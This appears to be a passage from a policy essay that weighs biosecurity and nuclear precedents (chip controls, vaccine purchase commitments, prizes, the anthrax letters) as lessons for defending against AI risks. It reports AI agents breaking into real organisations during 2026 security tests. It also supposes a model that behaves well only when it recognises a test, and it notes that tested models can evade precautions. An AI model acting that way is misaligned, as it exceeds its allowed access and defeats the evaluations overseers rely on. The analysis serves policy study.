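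Chip controls can slow the training of new frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but they can't do much about models already published, because running a model takes far fewer chips. A single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, for example, cost tens of dollars in computation. The controls also burden defenders in the restricted countries and give those countries a reason to build their own chip industries.

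The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2025 it put Zhipu, the company now called Z.ai, on its trade blacklist. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about 19 months later. The controls may well have delayed the model, but nobody can observe when it would have appeared without them.

The lesson carries over with changes. Screening each DNA order still works if the software keeps improving and every supplier uses it. Controlling the chip bottleneck can give people more time, but it can't separate good uses from bad ones. Buterin's emergency brake therefore treats every chip alike.

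### Pay for what markets underprovide

Protection against a disaster benefits everyone, so no single company earns enough from it to pay for all that society needs. Bengio and colleagues list several ways governments can make up the difference, including tax credits, public purchasing and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. Governments can also make harm more expensive through liability and insurance. The international report does not recommend any particular policy.

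Purchase commitments work best when the buyer can describe the product. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A vaccine already existed, so the donors could specify which strains a new one had to cover. Manufacturers expanded production to meet the demand.

Project BioShield shows that a clear description is not always enough. In November 2004, the US government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Payment depended on delivery, which protected taxpayers but left VaxGen with most of the risk. VaxGen ran into technical problems, and the government cancelled the contract two years after signing it. That month, Congress created an agency that could pay for intermediate steps as well as finished products.

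A developer will accept a purchase commitment if

p × q × payment > cost of development

where p is the chance that the developer succeeds and q is the chance that the buyer will still accept the product when it is ready. With development costs of $20 million and p at 0.2, the payment must exceed $100 million if q is 1. If q falls to 0.5, it must exceed $200 million. A smallpox treatment can have a fairly high q, but protection against fast-changing AI may have a low one.

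Alignment is especially hard to obtain through a purchase commitment. A government could promise $1 billion for a method that keeps advanced AI under control, but it would need a test to decide who had won. Developers would then optimise for that test, and a model might behave well only because it recognised the test. The government would therefore probably end up paying for a high score, whether or not the method kept AI under control.

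Prizes work better for tasks whose results judges can check automatically. In August 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what the systems should find. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The winning team received $4 million.

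The contest passed the steering test easily, since one agency set the goal and supplied the money. It did less well on separability, because the organisers wanted the teams to publish their systems and attackers can study published tools too. Its biggest weakness was timing, because a two-year prize may pay for something that general AI models will soon do anyway. Eight months after the final, Anthropic announced a general model that could find serious flaws in response to a one-sentence request.

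Short-term payments for finished work would reduce that risk, because they would fund only protection that people could use at once. If a fund paid a hypothetical $5,000 for each repair that maintainers accepted, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws still without a known patch in Anthropic's November count would cost about $22 million. People might rush to fix trivial flaws unless the fund paid more for serious ones. Maintainers would also need payment for reviewing the repairs, because their time is in short supply.

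The lesson carries over to AI in changed form, with money going to people, short contracts and outputs that somebody can check. Funders have promised money for such work. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that OpenAI's non-profit pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience. Other commitments were much smaller, such as a $2 million resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from AISI. The OpenAI pledge covers several causes, so the total doesn't show how much will go to protection.

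### Watch the hazards that defensive work creates

The government blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher. The FBI found unusual genetic variants in the posted spores and traced them to a flask in his laboratory. It also pointed to his late nights there around the time of the letters. Prosecutors suggested that his work on an anthrax vaccine was in trouble and that he wanted to revive interest in it.

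Other people also had access to the flask, and the scientific evidence was weaker than the government had implied. In 2011, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from the flask but could not prove it alone. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found weaknesses in how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The FBI maintained that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, not the science alone. Critics also had doubts because the FBI had earlier pursued a different biodefence researcher, Steven Hatfill, whose lawsuit the government settled in 2008 for about $5.8 million.

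The lesson holds even if Ivins was innocent, because the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used in their research. Another culprit would probably have obtained them, directly or indirectly, from such a laboratory.

In AI, a test can do damage without a disloyal employee. Agents broke into real organisations during OpenAI's and Anthropic's security tests in 2026. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that people would regard such actions as crimes if a human had taken them. Anthropic's review found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, and at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43. The rate came from a particular set-up mistake that Anthropic can correct, but the number of tests keeps growing and other mistakes are possible.

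The DNA-screening study shows how to limit such hazards. Wittmann and colleagues made none of the proteins, worked confidentially until an update was ready, and withheld some of their data and software. An independent non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate reason to see the withheld material. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the project's leader, said this was the first time a scientific publication had used such an arrangement.

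This caution limited what the study could show. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the study but noted that without laboratory work nobody could tell whether the redesigned proteins would behave like the originals. He added that such work might violate treaties against biological weapons. AI testers face a similar choice, because testing a model in an isolated simulation is safer than testing it on the open internet but gives less information about how the model behaves online.

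The prosecutors' theory about Ivins also suggests a milder concern about incentives. A company that sells both powerful AI and protection against it may earn more when customers are frightened. This is a good reason to have outsiders check both the threat and the proposed defence, though it is not evidence that any company has exaggerated a danger.

This lesson applies fully to AI. In both AI and anthrax research, defensive work is hard to separate from offensive work, and the threat can come from inside the defence programme. The lesson matters more for AI because defenders have less time, since the hazard begins before a model's release, and because the model being tested can look for ways around the precautions. The testing is relatively easy to steer, however, because a few companies and institutes run the most dangerous tests, so a small set of rules could cover most of them.

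### The six verdicts

| Lesson | Precedent | Verdict | Feature of AI that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare before the threat arrives | Rapid vaccine platforms | Survives in changed form: finish the protection in advance | Attacks can follow within hours of a new discovery. |
| Protect the target, whoever attacks | Wastewater surveillance and memory-safe languages | Survives | AI can do harm by many routes, and thousands of owners have to act. |
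| Replace the risky design | Research reactor fuel | Fails as a replacement, though Scientist AI may be useful as a guardrail | Customers want agents, and a predictor is easy to turn into one. |
| Put checks where suppliers are few | Controls on nuclear materials | Survives in changed form: screen DNA orders, and use chip controls only to gain time | Chips are general-purpose, and published models need few of them. |
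| Pay for what markets underprovide | Project BioShield | Survives in changed form: pay for people and for short, checkable work | New models quickly make specifications out of date, and alignment is hard to test. |
| Watch the hazards that defensive work creates | US biodefence research and the anthrax letters | Survives and becomes more important | The system under test can itself cause harm and evade precautions. |
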